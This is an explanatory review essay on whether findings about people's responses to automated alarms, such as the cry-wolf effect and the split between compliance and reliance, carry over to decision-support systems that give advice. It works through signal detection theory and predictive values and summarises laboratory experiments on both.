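# Do findings about automated alarms apply to systems that give advice?

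## What would it mean for alarm findings to apply to advice?

Automated alarms and decision-support systems both help a person judge whether something is wrong. An alarm system signals only when it registers enough evidence of a critical event. A decision-support system, or recommender, proposes a judgement or an action and leaves the decision to a person. (Software that suggests films or products is also called a recommender, but it is a different subject.) Researchers have studied people working with alarms since the 1960s, and two findings recur. False alarms and missed events change people's behaviour in different ways, and people can learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms. It is less settled whether the same holds for recommenders.

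A collision warning in a car is a typical alarm. Sensors measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the warning sounds when the software computes that a crash is likely. A typical recommender is a program that takes in a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and proposes a diagnosis, which a clinician then reviews, revises and finalizes. This example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in which the US Food and Drug Administration explains which medical programs it regulates.

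A collision warning and a diagnostic program can err in the same two ways. The warning can sound when no crash is coming, or fail to sound when one is. The program can propose pneumonia for a patient who does not have it, or omit it for a patient who does. Suppose engineers retune the warning so that most of its errors are false alarms, and drivers begin to respond to it more slowly. If engineers retuned the program in the same way, so that it proposed pneumonia too readily, would clinicians start to discount its proposals too?

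### Four outcomes and one threshold

Signal detection theory is the usual tool for describing such errors. It covers any detector, human or machine, that sorts ambiguous evidence into "present" and "absent", and each case it sorts ends in one of four ways:

- a hit: the condition is present and the detector indicates it
- a miss, or false negative: the condition is present and the detector indicates that it is absent, perhaps only by silence
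- a false positive, or false alarm when the detector is an alarm: the condition is absent and the detector indicates that it is present
- a correct rejection: the condition is absent and the detector indicates as much

The hit rate is the share of present cases that end in a hit. The false-alarm rate is the share of *absent* cases that end in a false positive. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be vastly different.

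*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the simplest version of the theory for people working with automated classifiers. This version reduces all the evidence about a case to one number. The numbers for cases without the condition follow a bell curve, and those for cases with it follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards higher numbers. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate instead.) At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. The paper treats a d′ of 0.6 as a very low ability to tell the two kinds of case apart and 3 as a very high one.

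Since the curves overlap, somebody has to choose a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system indicates "present". Raising the threshold cuts off more of the lower curve, so false positives fall, but it also cuts off more of the upper curve, so misses rise. Lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a larger d′, which takes better sensors, better algorithms or more time. But time is limited in a car. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, that an earlier alert leaves the driver more room to avoid the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary.

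So a designer with a fixed detector chooses an error balance, the proportion of false positives to misses. The theory also gives the best choice for a detector working alone. Let b be the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is truly present. The threshold should then sit at the point where the evidence is β times as likely to come from a present case as from an absent one, with

β = ((1 − b) / b) × (value of a correct rejection over a false positive) / (value of a hit over a miss)

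The formula sets a higher threshold when the condition is rare and a lower one when a miss would do serious harm. According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The alarm findings are relevant because the formula leaves out the person who has to respond.

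### How much a signal is worth

A driver who hears a warning does not need to know the hit rate. The useful quantity is the chance that a crash is really coming, now that the warning has sounded. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Its counterpart, the negative predictive value or NPV, is the chance that all is well, given that the system is silent or indicates "absent". Both follow from Bayes' theorem. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

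PPV = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

NPV = ((1 − F) × (1 − b)) / ((1 − F) × (1 − b) + (1 − H) × b)

Take a detector with a d′ of 3.29, better than the level that Douer and Meyer count as very high, and a condition present in 1% of cases. Put the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the lower curve. Five percent of absent cases lie beyond it. The same point lies 1.645 standard deviations below the centre of the upper curve, so 95% of present cases lie beyond it too. Now move the threshold up to 2.33. The false-alarm rate drops to 1%, but the threshold is now only 0.96 standard deviations below the upper centre, and the hit rate drops to about 83%. In 10,000 cases, the two settings give these results:

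| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 83 |
| Misses | 5 | 17 |
| False positives | 495 | 99 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| PPV | about 16% | about 46% |
| NPV | 99.95% | 99.83% |

Although the detector is excellent, five in six of its signals are false at the lower threshold, and more than half are false at the higher one. This is because there are 99 absent cases for every present one, so even a small error rate among the absent cases produces more false alarms than hits. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings can be true. To reduce false positives to the number of misses in the example, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed about 29%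 of present cases.

Which of the two settings is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false positive. By the formula for β, the lower threshold is right if finding a case is worth 99 times as much as avoiding a false positive, and the higher one is right if it is worth about ten times as much. For many real hazards, either setting could be the better one.

The table also implies that laboratory results may be hard to apply elsewhere, because experimenters usually make the condition common to avoid long waits for a signal. In Douer and Meyer's experiment on factory inspection, 40% of items were defective. At a base rate of 50%, the detector in the example would have a PPV of 95% at its lower threshold, compared with 16% at a base rate of 1%. Changing the error balance also affects the PPV less when the condition is common. Wickens and Colcombe compared a warning that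 gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses with one that gave 16 false alarms and 4 misses, in sets of 80 aircraft of which 46 were on a conflicting course. By the formula above, the first has a PPV of 78% and the second 72%. This fourfold change in the error balance moved the PPV by six points, whereas a change of threshold in the 1% example moves it by thirty.

People also experience one kind of error far more than the other. In 10,000 cases, someone who works with the lower setting will have 495 false positives and five misses, and may never learn of the misses unless somebody reports them. So what people could learn about a system by using it differs a good deal from what they could calculate with the formulas.

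### Compliance, reliance and following advice

Meyer's 2004 analysis, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting as though a hazard is present when the system indicates that it is, as when a driver brakes at a warning. Reliance is acting as though a hazard is absent when the system indicates that it is absent or stays silent, as when a driver glances at the radio because no warning has sounded. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other.

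In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler restate Meyer's analysis, in which compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, because they lower the PPV, and misses should reduce reliance, because they lower the NPV. This analysis describes what a reasonable person would do, and people in alarm experiments depart from it in a consistent way.

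To define what it means to depend on a system, it helps to treat the person as a second detector, with their own evidence and threshold. An inspector looking at a doubtful part should need less visual evidence to reject it when a light is red than when there is no light, and more when the light is green. Wiczorek and colleagues measure compliance and reliance as these shifts from how the same person judges without the system. A shift of zero means the person is ignoring the system. The measure works equally well for a light, a siren or a sentence of advice, which is one reason to think we can answer whether findings about alarms apply to advice.

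It also shows that low compliance need not be a mistake. With a PPV of 16%, a signal still raises the chance of the condition from 1% to 16%, so ignoring it completely would usually be foolish. But it could be sensible to treat the signal as a reason to check, and to act only if the check confirms the condition.

Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly than Meyer does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people deciding with AI help. In that literature, "reliance" means adopting the system's advice, whatever the advice is. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A radiologist who accepts an AI system's verdict of "tumour present" is therefore relying on it in this sense but complying with it in Meyer's terms. If the verdict is wrong, a study that counts over-reliance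 groups this false positive with misses, where the radiologist accepted a wrong "no tumour". The alarm findings are about the difference between these two cases, so an overall acceptance rate cannot confirm or refute the alarm pattern unless the experimenters also report it separately for the two kinds of advice. "Following advice" is a safer name for the broad notion, with "reliance" kept for Meyer's narrow one.

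Meyer's terms can also be applied to systems that give recommendations. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define compliance as taking the action specified by "an alarm or recommendation". They also stress that both terms describe behaviour and imply nothing about trust, since people who report high trust in a machine sometimes switch it off, and people who report low trust sometimes keep using it. If users say in a questionnaire that they trust an adviser less because it is prone to false alarms, that is therefore weak evidence that they comply with it less.

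### Ignoring too much and following too much

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond more slowly or less often to a system's signals after experiencing false alarms. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for a reduced response after exposure to many alarms, especially alarms that need no action. Such alarms may be correct by the detector's own criteria. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which are random activations that the driver cannot connect with any threat, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classes a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. For example, a warning about a car that is already turning off the road is unnecessary. The driver can see why it sounded, and may think no worse of the system. An experimenter who counts both kinds as false positives might draw unclear conclusions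 about the effects of false positives. The same problem arises when a program proposes a diagnosis that the clinician has good reason to set aside.

Research on advice has tended to focus on the opposite failure, automation bias, in which people follow a system against better available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of experiments, divides the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The FDA uses nearly the same definitions for clinical software. In Meyer's terms, an omission error is reliance on a miss. A commission error is often compliance with a false positive, but it can also mean following the wrong instruction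 about a real event.

One of Skitka's experiments found both errors with the same aid. Students did a simulated flight task, some with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do about them, so it was part alarm and part recommender. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. When the aid gave no prompt for six events, students using it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Results like these make it risky to assume that people treat errors in advice as they treat false alarms, although six rare errors in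 a long session can't show much about how people would respond to frequent ones.

### Three things that could transfer

"Do the alarm findings apply to advice?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is only about direction. It predicts that people act less readily on a recommender's "present" when its errors shift towards false positives, and less readily on its "absent" when they shift towards misses. An experiment could support this claim by finding any measurable difference in the predicted direction. The claim could also fail, for instance if either kind of error made people discount everything the recommender proposed.

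A finding about the size of an effect has to meet a stricter test than one about its direction. Suppose that a fall in PPV from 95% to 75% makes people disregard a certain share of alarms. For that finding to apply to advice, the same fall would have to make them disregard a similar share of recommendations. The effect could have the same direction for advice but be larger, or be too small for any hospital to notice. Size is also harder to compare, because alarm researchers often measure how many seconds a person takes to respond, and a clinician reading a proposed diagnosis may not be timed. And because PPV depends on the base rate, two studies with the same error balance may have exposed people to systems with very different PPVs.

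People also draw design rules from the findings, such as "avoid false alarms". Such a rule depends on the direction and size of the effect, and on how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers dispute this one even for alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm outperformed a person alone only when false alarms were fairly rare. In their own study, student pilots complied less with the warning that gave four false alarms for every miss, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they were more accurate with it and flew better while using it. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified.

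The 1% example shows how both results could be right. If people act on every signal, they find 95 of the 100 cases with the lower threshold and 83 with the higher one. Suppose the extra false positives lead people to skip some signals at random under the lower threshold, while they still act on every signal under the higher one. Once they skip more than about one signal in eight, they find fewer cases with the lower threshold than with the higher one. If they instead use their own evidence to pick out the false signals, they can skip far more than that and still find more cases with the lower threshold. So the rule for a recommender depends on how many of its positive proposals people reject after a run of false ones, and on how well they choose which to reject.

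## What do alarm experiments show about false alarms and misses?

Researchers can test Meyer's prediction that compliance depends on an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance depends on its negative predictive value (NPV). If a collision warning never gives false alarms, a driver has no reason to hesitate when it sounds, even if it misses half of all hazards. A driver whose warning gives many false alarms but never misses a hazard can still relax while it is silent.

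The weak version of this prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The strong version adds that false alarms don't affect reliance and misses don't affect compliance. A crossover is an effect that contradicts the strong version, such as false alarms making people less willing to trust silence. Experiments support the weak version fairly well, but their results on crossovers conflict.

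### Do the effects stay separate?

In an early test, published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints and search for targets. The pilots also watched four gauges for system failures, with help from an alarm. When the alarm missed more failures, only reliance suffered. When it gave more false alarms, both compliance and reliance appeared to suffer, but the experiment was not sensitive enough to establish the effect on reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes this result and reports a new experiment with a more sensitive measure and many more errors.

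Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball inside a box. Meanwhile, they watched a gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine the positions of a bar and a needle into one number, then work out whether it was within, say, 800 of 5,500. One group had no alarm. The other groups had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them what to expect. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a failure. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, but one made only false alarms and the other made only misses.

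| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits and misses | – | 40 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 8 and 32 |
| False alarms and correct rejections | – | 0 and 40 | 32 and 8 | 0 and 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond to a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Students' d′ at detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

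False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a true alarm, while misses did not slow them. This is what Meyer's analysis predicts for compliance. The slowed students still agreed with 93% of true alarms. They seem to have checked the gauge before agreeing, but they also accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone alarm were more careful when it was silent, and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

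In the joystick task, students with the false-alarm-prone alarm had an average tracking error of 243 in the seconds before any alarm or failure, compared with 182 for those with the miss-prone alarm and no more than 131 in either of the other groups. This was surprising because the false-alarm-prone alarm never missed a failure. Its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and controlled the ball as well as the students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance.

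The tracking result has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone system sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who came to expect alarms and planned to check them had a good reason to read the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that these students were slow to decide even after the alarm, but that might only mean that reading ahead didn't help much. The groups were also small, with about eight students each, and the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that false alarms harm a person's other work more than misses do, although false alarms clearly did more harm to the detection of failures.

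In 2009, Rice found a different pattern when people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that indicated whether it had detected one. False alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance, but false alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance only a little, and misses did the reverse.

Each imperfect alarm in Dixon's experiment was always right either when it sounded or when it was silent, which may have made its errors unusually obvious. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 60 students red and green cues that could both be wrong. The students looked at a blurry grid of nine digits for two seconds and judged whether it contained a 3. Before they saw the grid, a red cue indicated that it did or a green cue indicated that it did not. For half of the students, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time.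 For the other half, these rates were swapped.

As in Dixon's experiment, false alarms (wrong red cues) reduced students' reliance on green cues, but misses (wrong green cues) had no measurable effect on compliance with red ones. Students whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on green cues. Those whose red cues were right 75% of the time did not rely on green cues at all, even though nine in ten green cues were right. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

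By contrast, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no obvious crossovers in four experiments with 256 people. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where a red light indicated a faulty container of product and a green light a sound one. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied the PPV from 10% to 90% by changing the share of containers that were faulty. In the first experiment, everyone with a PPV of 50% or less still relied on the green light, including those for whom 90% of alarms were false.

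This result is not decisive either. A lower base rate reduces the PPV and raises the NPV, so the people with the most false alarms also had the most accurate green lights. At a PPV of 10%, the NPV was 98%. Those accurate green lights could have hidden a modest crossover, and Manzey and colleagues accept that they did not design the experiments to look for one.

Wickens and Colcombe's study may be closer to a designer's practical question, though, because it compared real changes of threshold. Lowering a threshold reduces the PPV but also raises the NPV. Wiczorek and colleagues could reduce one and hold the other fixed only by making the whole system less sensitive, with a d′ of 1.93 instead of 3.03. Wickens and Colcombe's false-alarm-prone cockpit warning had the lower PPV, but its NPV was 82%, up from 71%. Pilots flew better with it, perhaps partly because they relied more on its silence.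 So even if false alarms reduce reliance when nothing else changes, a lower threshold can still increase reliance overall.

### Why would false alarms make people distrust silence?

People may notice false alarms more than misses (the salience explanation). A false alarm interrupts someone, who then looks and finds nothing wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Dixon and colleagues suggest that noticeable errors lower people's overall trust, until they regard the system as error-prone and stop distinguishing between its errors. Rice and McCarley supported this explanation in 2011 with an experiment in which the asymmetry shrank when the aid did not display its false alarms as explicit messages.

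The grid experiment weakens this explanation. Every grid came with a visible red or green cue, and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. A false red cue was therefore no easier to notice than a false green one, but it still did more damage. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that salience in its simplest form cannot explain their results, but they leave open whether people pay more attention to red cues even when both colours are equally visible.

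They also suggest that people fear missing something more than raising an unnecessary alarm. If so, anything that lowers their confidence in a system will first make them reluctant to trust its silence. The chemical plant experiments partly support this. When participants could check a container before deciding, those whose alarms had a PPV of 90% mostly accepted them without checking, accepting a 10% risk of reworking a sound container. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% faced the same risk of error if they ignored an alarm, but they checked nearly every one. Both errors carried the same points penalty. When the accuracy of green lights fell only slightly, from 98% to 93%, the share that participants checked rose from almost none to about 40%.

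People may have brought this caution with them from outside the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues point out that the chemical plant story might have made misses seem worse than the points implied. If so, the fear of misses would still be real, but its strength would depend on the setting.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested salience against trust more directly. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses, and the researchers made the two errors equally salient. Both kinds of aid reduced trust by similar amounts, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one.

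The similar loss of trust did not produce similar behaviour, as it should have if errors affected behaviour only through a general feeling of trust. This suggests that people form separate expectations about signals and silence, roughly as Meyer's analysis requires. A trust questionnaire could therefore have missed the difference. However, this comparison between two flawed aids cannot rule out a crossover, because false alarms could reduce reliance compared with a perfect aid and still leave it higher than misses do.

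I think "false alarms and misses have different effects" is therefore a safer conclusion than "false alarms are worse".

### How reliable does an alarm have to be?

A bad enough alarm is worse than none, so researchers have tried to find the point at which an aid stops helping. Wickens and Colcombe put it at a reliability of about 75%, citing an experiment by Maltz and Shinar and a 2007 literature review by Wickens and Dixon. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. If the detector has no bias towards either error and the condition is present in half of all cases, 75% reliability corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35.

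This cut-off is a rough guide at best. Dixon's two imperfect alarms were both 60% reliable, well below the cut-off, but only the false-alarm-prone one left students clearly worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. In the grid experiment, the weaker cues were correct about 81% of the time, well above the cut-off, but practised students did no better with them (a d′ of 1.46) than without them (1.41). They would have done better by copying the cue every time, since its d′ was 1.93. The stronger cues, which were correct about 92% of the time, raised students' d′ from 1.18 to 2.39.

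Reliability is also a poor measure when the condition is rare. At its lower threshold, the detector in the earlier example was right 95% of the time, which is far above any proposed cut-off, yet most of its alarms were false. A detector that never sounded would have been right 99% of the time. A hospital or a car maker therefore can't use the 75% figure to judge whether people will put up with an alarm. They would need to know the PPV and the NPV, and what people can do when they doubt a signal.

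### Checking an alarm instead of ignoring it

Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. Suppose that an unnecessary response costs F and a missed condition costs M. Responding to an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − PPV) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of PPV × M. Someone who can't get any more information should therefore respond when

PPV > F / (F + M)

If the two errors cost the same, the break-even PPV is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much, it is 10%.

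In the chemical plant experiments, participants gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so the break-even PPV was 50%. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers showed them the system's true error counts. By the second half, students whose system had a PPV of 10% responded to about 16% of alarms, while those whose system had a PPV of 70% or 90% responded to almost all of them.

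Students used very different strategies, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all. Responding to some alarms at random was a poor strategy because students couldn't tell which ones were true. At a PPV of 10% or 30%, they would have scored more points by ignoring every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm went off. The cry-wolf effect here was therefore partly a sensible response to the scoring, and some students showed less of it than the scoring justified.

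The second experiment let 80 new students check a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not earn points on a separate arithmetic task, but it always showed whether the alarm was true. The habit of ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even with a PPV of 10%, no student ignored more than nine alarms in ten, and checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but on only 82% when it was 70%, because they checked fewer alarms when most were true.

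This accuracy took time. Students with a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. They no longer ignored alarms, but they did not go back to acting on them immediately. If the cry-wolf effect includes slower responses as well as rarer ones, checking replaced the rarer responses with slower ones. An eight-second delay doesn't matter much for a container of chemicals, but it would make a collision warning useless.

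Manzey and colleagues then tried to bring the effect back. The third experiment lengthened the full check to about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment restored the shorter check and gave another 60 people an extra task, opening and closing valves in a fixed order. People whose alarms had a PPV of 10% now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. People whose alarms had a PPV of 30% still mostly checked. Being busy with other things seems to have discouraged checking more than the length of the check did, at least over the range that the experiments covered.

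These conditions favored checking. In many workplaces, the result of a check is uncertain, and responding to an alarm takes more than a click. Where nobody can check and a miss would be dangerous, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders about how to respond. Airline crews, for example, must already respond to every collision-avoidance warning, whatever the PPV.

### The same error rate can produce different behaviour

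Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that behaviour depends on the description of the task as well as on predictive values, so people may respond differently to two systems with the same values. Seventy-two students did the grid task again, now with the option to look at the grid a second time. They gained ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost two for a second look. A second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

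Half of the students thought of the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, which showed red and green cues. The other half thought of it as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which showed dark and light blue cues. Within each half, some students had a false-alarm-prone system with a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%, others a miss-prone system with these values reversed, and the rest a neutral system with both at 80%.

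The description changed behaviour only for the false-alarm-prone system. Students who thought they were screening for cancer rechecked more with this system than with any other, after both red and green cues, while those who thought they were sorting tissue rechecked less with it than with any other. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that perceived risk determines whether false alarms also affect reliance. That seems plausible, but one description also called the system an alarm and the other a decision aid, and the colours and labels changed too. With only 12 students in each combination of system and description, it is hard to be confident about which change mattered.

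People's responses also depend on why a false alarm happened. Lees and Lee tested their distinction between false and unnecessary alarms on 64 drivers in a simulator, who met 17 traffic events, five of which required them to act. Some drivers had an accurate warning system and some had none. Two other groups had systems that sounded 17 times, so both had a PPV of 29%. One of these groups had random false alarms, and the other had unnecessary ones, for instance when another car was parking. The random alarms reduced trust and compliance, while the unnecessary ones supported both during later events.

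The simulator drive also contained far more unneeded alarms than a typical drive on the road. Lees and Lee cite a road test in which false alarms occurred about 0.45 times per 100 miles. At that rate, a driver would need to cover nearly 2,700 miles to encounter the experiment's 12 unneeded alarms. The experiment can show how people respond to many errors in a short time, but people who encounter the same errors over several months might forget them, or might have more time to work out their causes.

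A study of road hazards found that drivers can disregard a warning that is usually right. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam videos with warning beeps. In their first experiment, 46 drivers judged whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every video contained a hazard, but a fifth of the videos in the warning block had no beeps. Drivers responded faster when they heard the beeps, and an early warning helped more than a late one.

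In the second experiment, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and the beeps could be false alarms. For some of the 48 drivers, the beeps correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80% of videos. For the rest, they were correct in 50%, no better than chance. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. But when there was no hazard, drivers reported its absence more quickly with the beeps.

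Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, regardless of the false alarm rate. Even the drivers with the better warning heard 20 false alarms, whereas several earlier simulator studies that found more tolerance used eight or fewer. But the two experiments also differed in that drivers in the first knew a hazard was coming and could take the beeps as a cue to answer. Drivers in the second also located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, so a warning could not improve their performance much. They may have ignored the beeps because they could see the road well, and a distracted driver might have found the same beeps useful.

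### The most defensible version

People respond more slowly or less often to a system's alarms once they have learned that most of them are false. If they have learned that the system misses things, they watch more closely while it is silent. The direction of both effects was the same across several laboratory tasks, and also when Jackson and colleagues made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. In some settings, false alarms probably also make people rely less on the system's silence, but most of the evidence comes from small experiments, and a lower alarm threshold can offset this effect by making silence more trustworthy.

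The finding that people ignore alarms altogether is narrower. They are most likely to do so when the PPV is low, they cannot check an alarm or are too busy to, the false alarms seem random, and a miss does not seem much worse than an unnecessary response. If people can check quickly, they tend to do that instead, and false alarms then waste their time. Most of the evidence comes from students who met dozens of errors in a session or two, and the condition the alarm was meant to detect was often present in about half of all cases. There is no single level of reliability at which people stop responding to alarms, and the size of an effect in one of these tasks is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

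## What changes when a system advises instead of sounding an alarm?

The case for expecting the alarm findings to apply to advice fits into four steps:

1. People act more readily on an output that is usually right than on one that is often wrong.
2. A recommender that answers a yes/no question has two outputs, "present" and "absent". It therefore has a PPV and an NPV, as an alarm does.
3. Lowering its threshold reduces the PPV and raises the NPV. Raising the threshold does the reverse.
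4. So people should comply less with a recommender whose errors are mostly false positives, and rely less on one whose errors are mostly misses.

The arithmetic in this argument holds for any ordinary detector with two outputs, and no other step depends on a siren or a flashing light. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that people respond to how often each output has been right or that the recommender really answers yes or no. Either denial is reasonable for some systems.

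### One person, two thresholds

Signal detection theory models alarms and yes/no advice the same way. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automated monitor as one detection system in which both watch noisy, partly overlapping information. The threshold that was best for the monitor alone was not best for the pair. They concluded that designers could improve results a lot by setting the threshold with the person's workload in mind.

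In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, which describes how the person should use each output. ("Criterion" is another word for threshold.) The person keeps two thresholds, a lower one after "present" and a higher one after "absent", like the inspector with the red and green lights. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the rule for the best threshold when both errors cost the same. It is the earlier formula for β with p, the chance that the condition is present given the output, in place of the base rate:

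β = (1 − p) / p

After "present", p is the PPV. After "absent", it is 1 minus the NPV. A supplement on the model, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, converts β into a position on the scale of evidence:

c = ln(β) / d′

Here d′ is the person's own sensitivity, and c is the distance from their threshold to the midpoint between the two bell curves. Someone who sees poorly has a small d′ and should move their threshold further.

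Suppose that a factory inspector has a d′ of 1.68, and half of the parts are faulty. A program with a d′ of about 1.03 recommends "sort out" or "pass" for each part. Its designer can choose between two thresholds, which give these results for 100 parts:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort out", part faulty | 45 | 20 |
| "Sort out", part sound | 30 | 5 |
| "Pass", part faulty | 5 | 30 |
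| "Pass", part sound | 20 | 45 |
| PPV | 60% | 80% |
| NPV | 80% | 60% |
| Best shift after "sort out" | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Best shift after "pass" | 0.83 | 0.24 |

With the low threshold, the inspector should barely shift after "sort out" and more than three times as far after "pass". The high threshold reverses this. This is the same pattern as with alarms, and the calculation does not depend on whether the program is an alarm.

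In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), eighty students judged from the lengths of bars whether products were faulty. For every product, the system showed a red or green cue with the words "Sort out" or "Pass". Wiczorek and Meyer call this an alarm system, although it gave advice on every product. The chemical plant and digit-grid experiments also used an explicit cue for "absent". So part of the evidence about alarms comes from systems that could equally be called yes/no recommenders.

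### Do people use the two thresholds?

People rely more on a system when it is more accurate, but not by as much as they should. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, 60 students sorted rectangles by length with the help of red and green indications. When students with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 used a system with the same d′, the gap between their thresholds for the two indications was 1.2 standard deviations, compared with an ideal of 1.6. When they used a system with a d′ of 2.3, the gap widened to 2.0, but the ideal was 3.9. With the better system's help they achieved a d′ of only 2.0, so they would have done better by copying its indications.

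Bartlett and McCarley found much the same in three experiments with 113 adults, who judged whether images contained more orange or more blue dots. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared and was right 93% of the time. People shifted their thresholds towards the aid's answer by roughly half the ideal amount. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call the strategy suggested by such results "sluggish". If people are equally sluggish with recommenders, a change in error balance should affect them less than the table implies.

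But these experiments don't establish that people track the PPV and NPV separately. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with an aid will make a person's threshold appear to shift after each output. They compared people's accuracy with the predictions of seven models, and probability matching came closest. In this model, a person who disagrees with the aid gives way with a probability equal to its overall reliability. Both versions of the factory program are right about 65 parts in 100, so a probability matcher would treat them identically despite their different balance of errors.

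Probability matching can't fully explain people's responses, because it predicted much larger threshold shifts than people made. People also responded differently to Dixon's two alarms, which were equally reliable overall. But the rival model shows that a convincing test needs an adviser whose PPV and NPV differ. If they are equal, the test can't distinguish someone who tracks both from someone who has only a general impression of the adviser's accuracy.

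People also need some way to learn how often each output is right. In Wiczorek and Meyer's 2019 experiment, students relied too little on a system that was more accurate than they were, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right made them rely on it more. With many recommenders, nobody learns the outcome of the advice for months, if ever. Someone using one might never discover that its "present" outputs are often wrong, especially if they judge from the same information as the program and tend to make the same mistakes.

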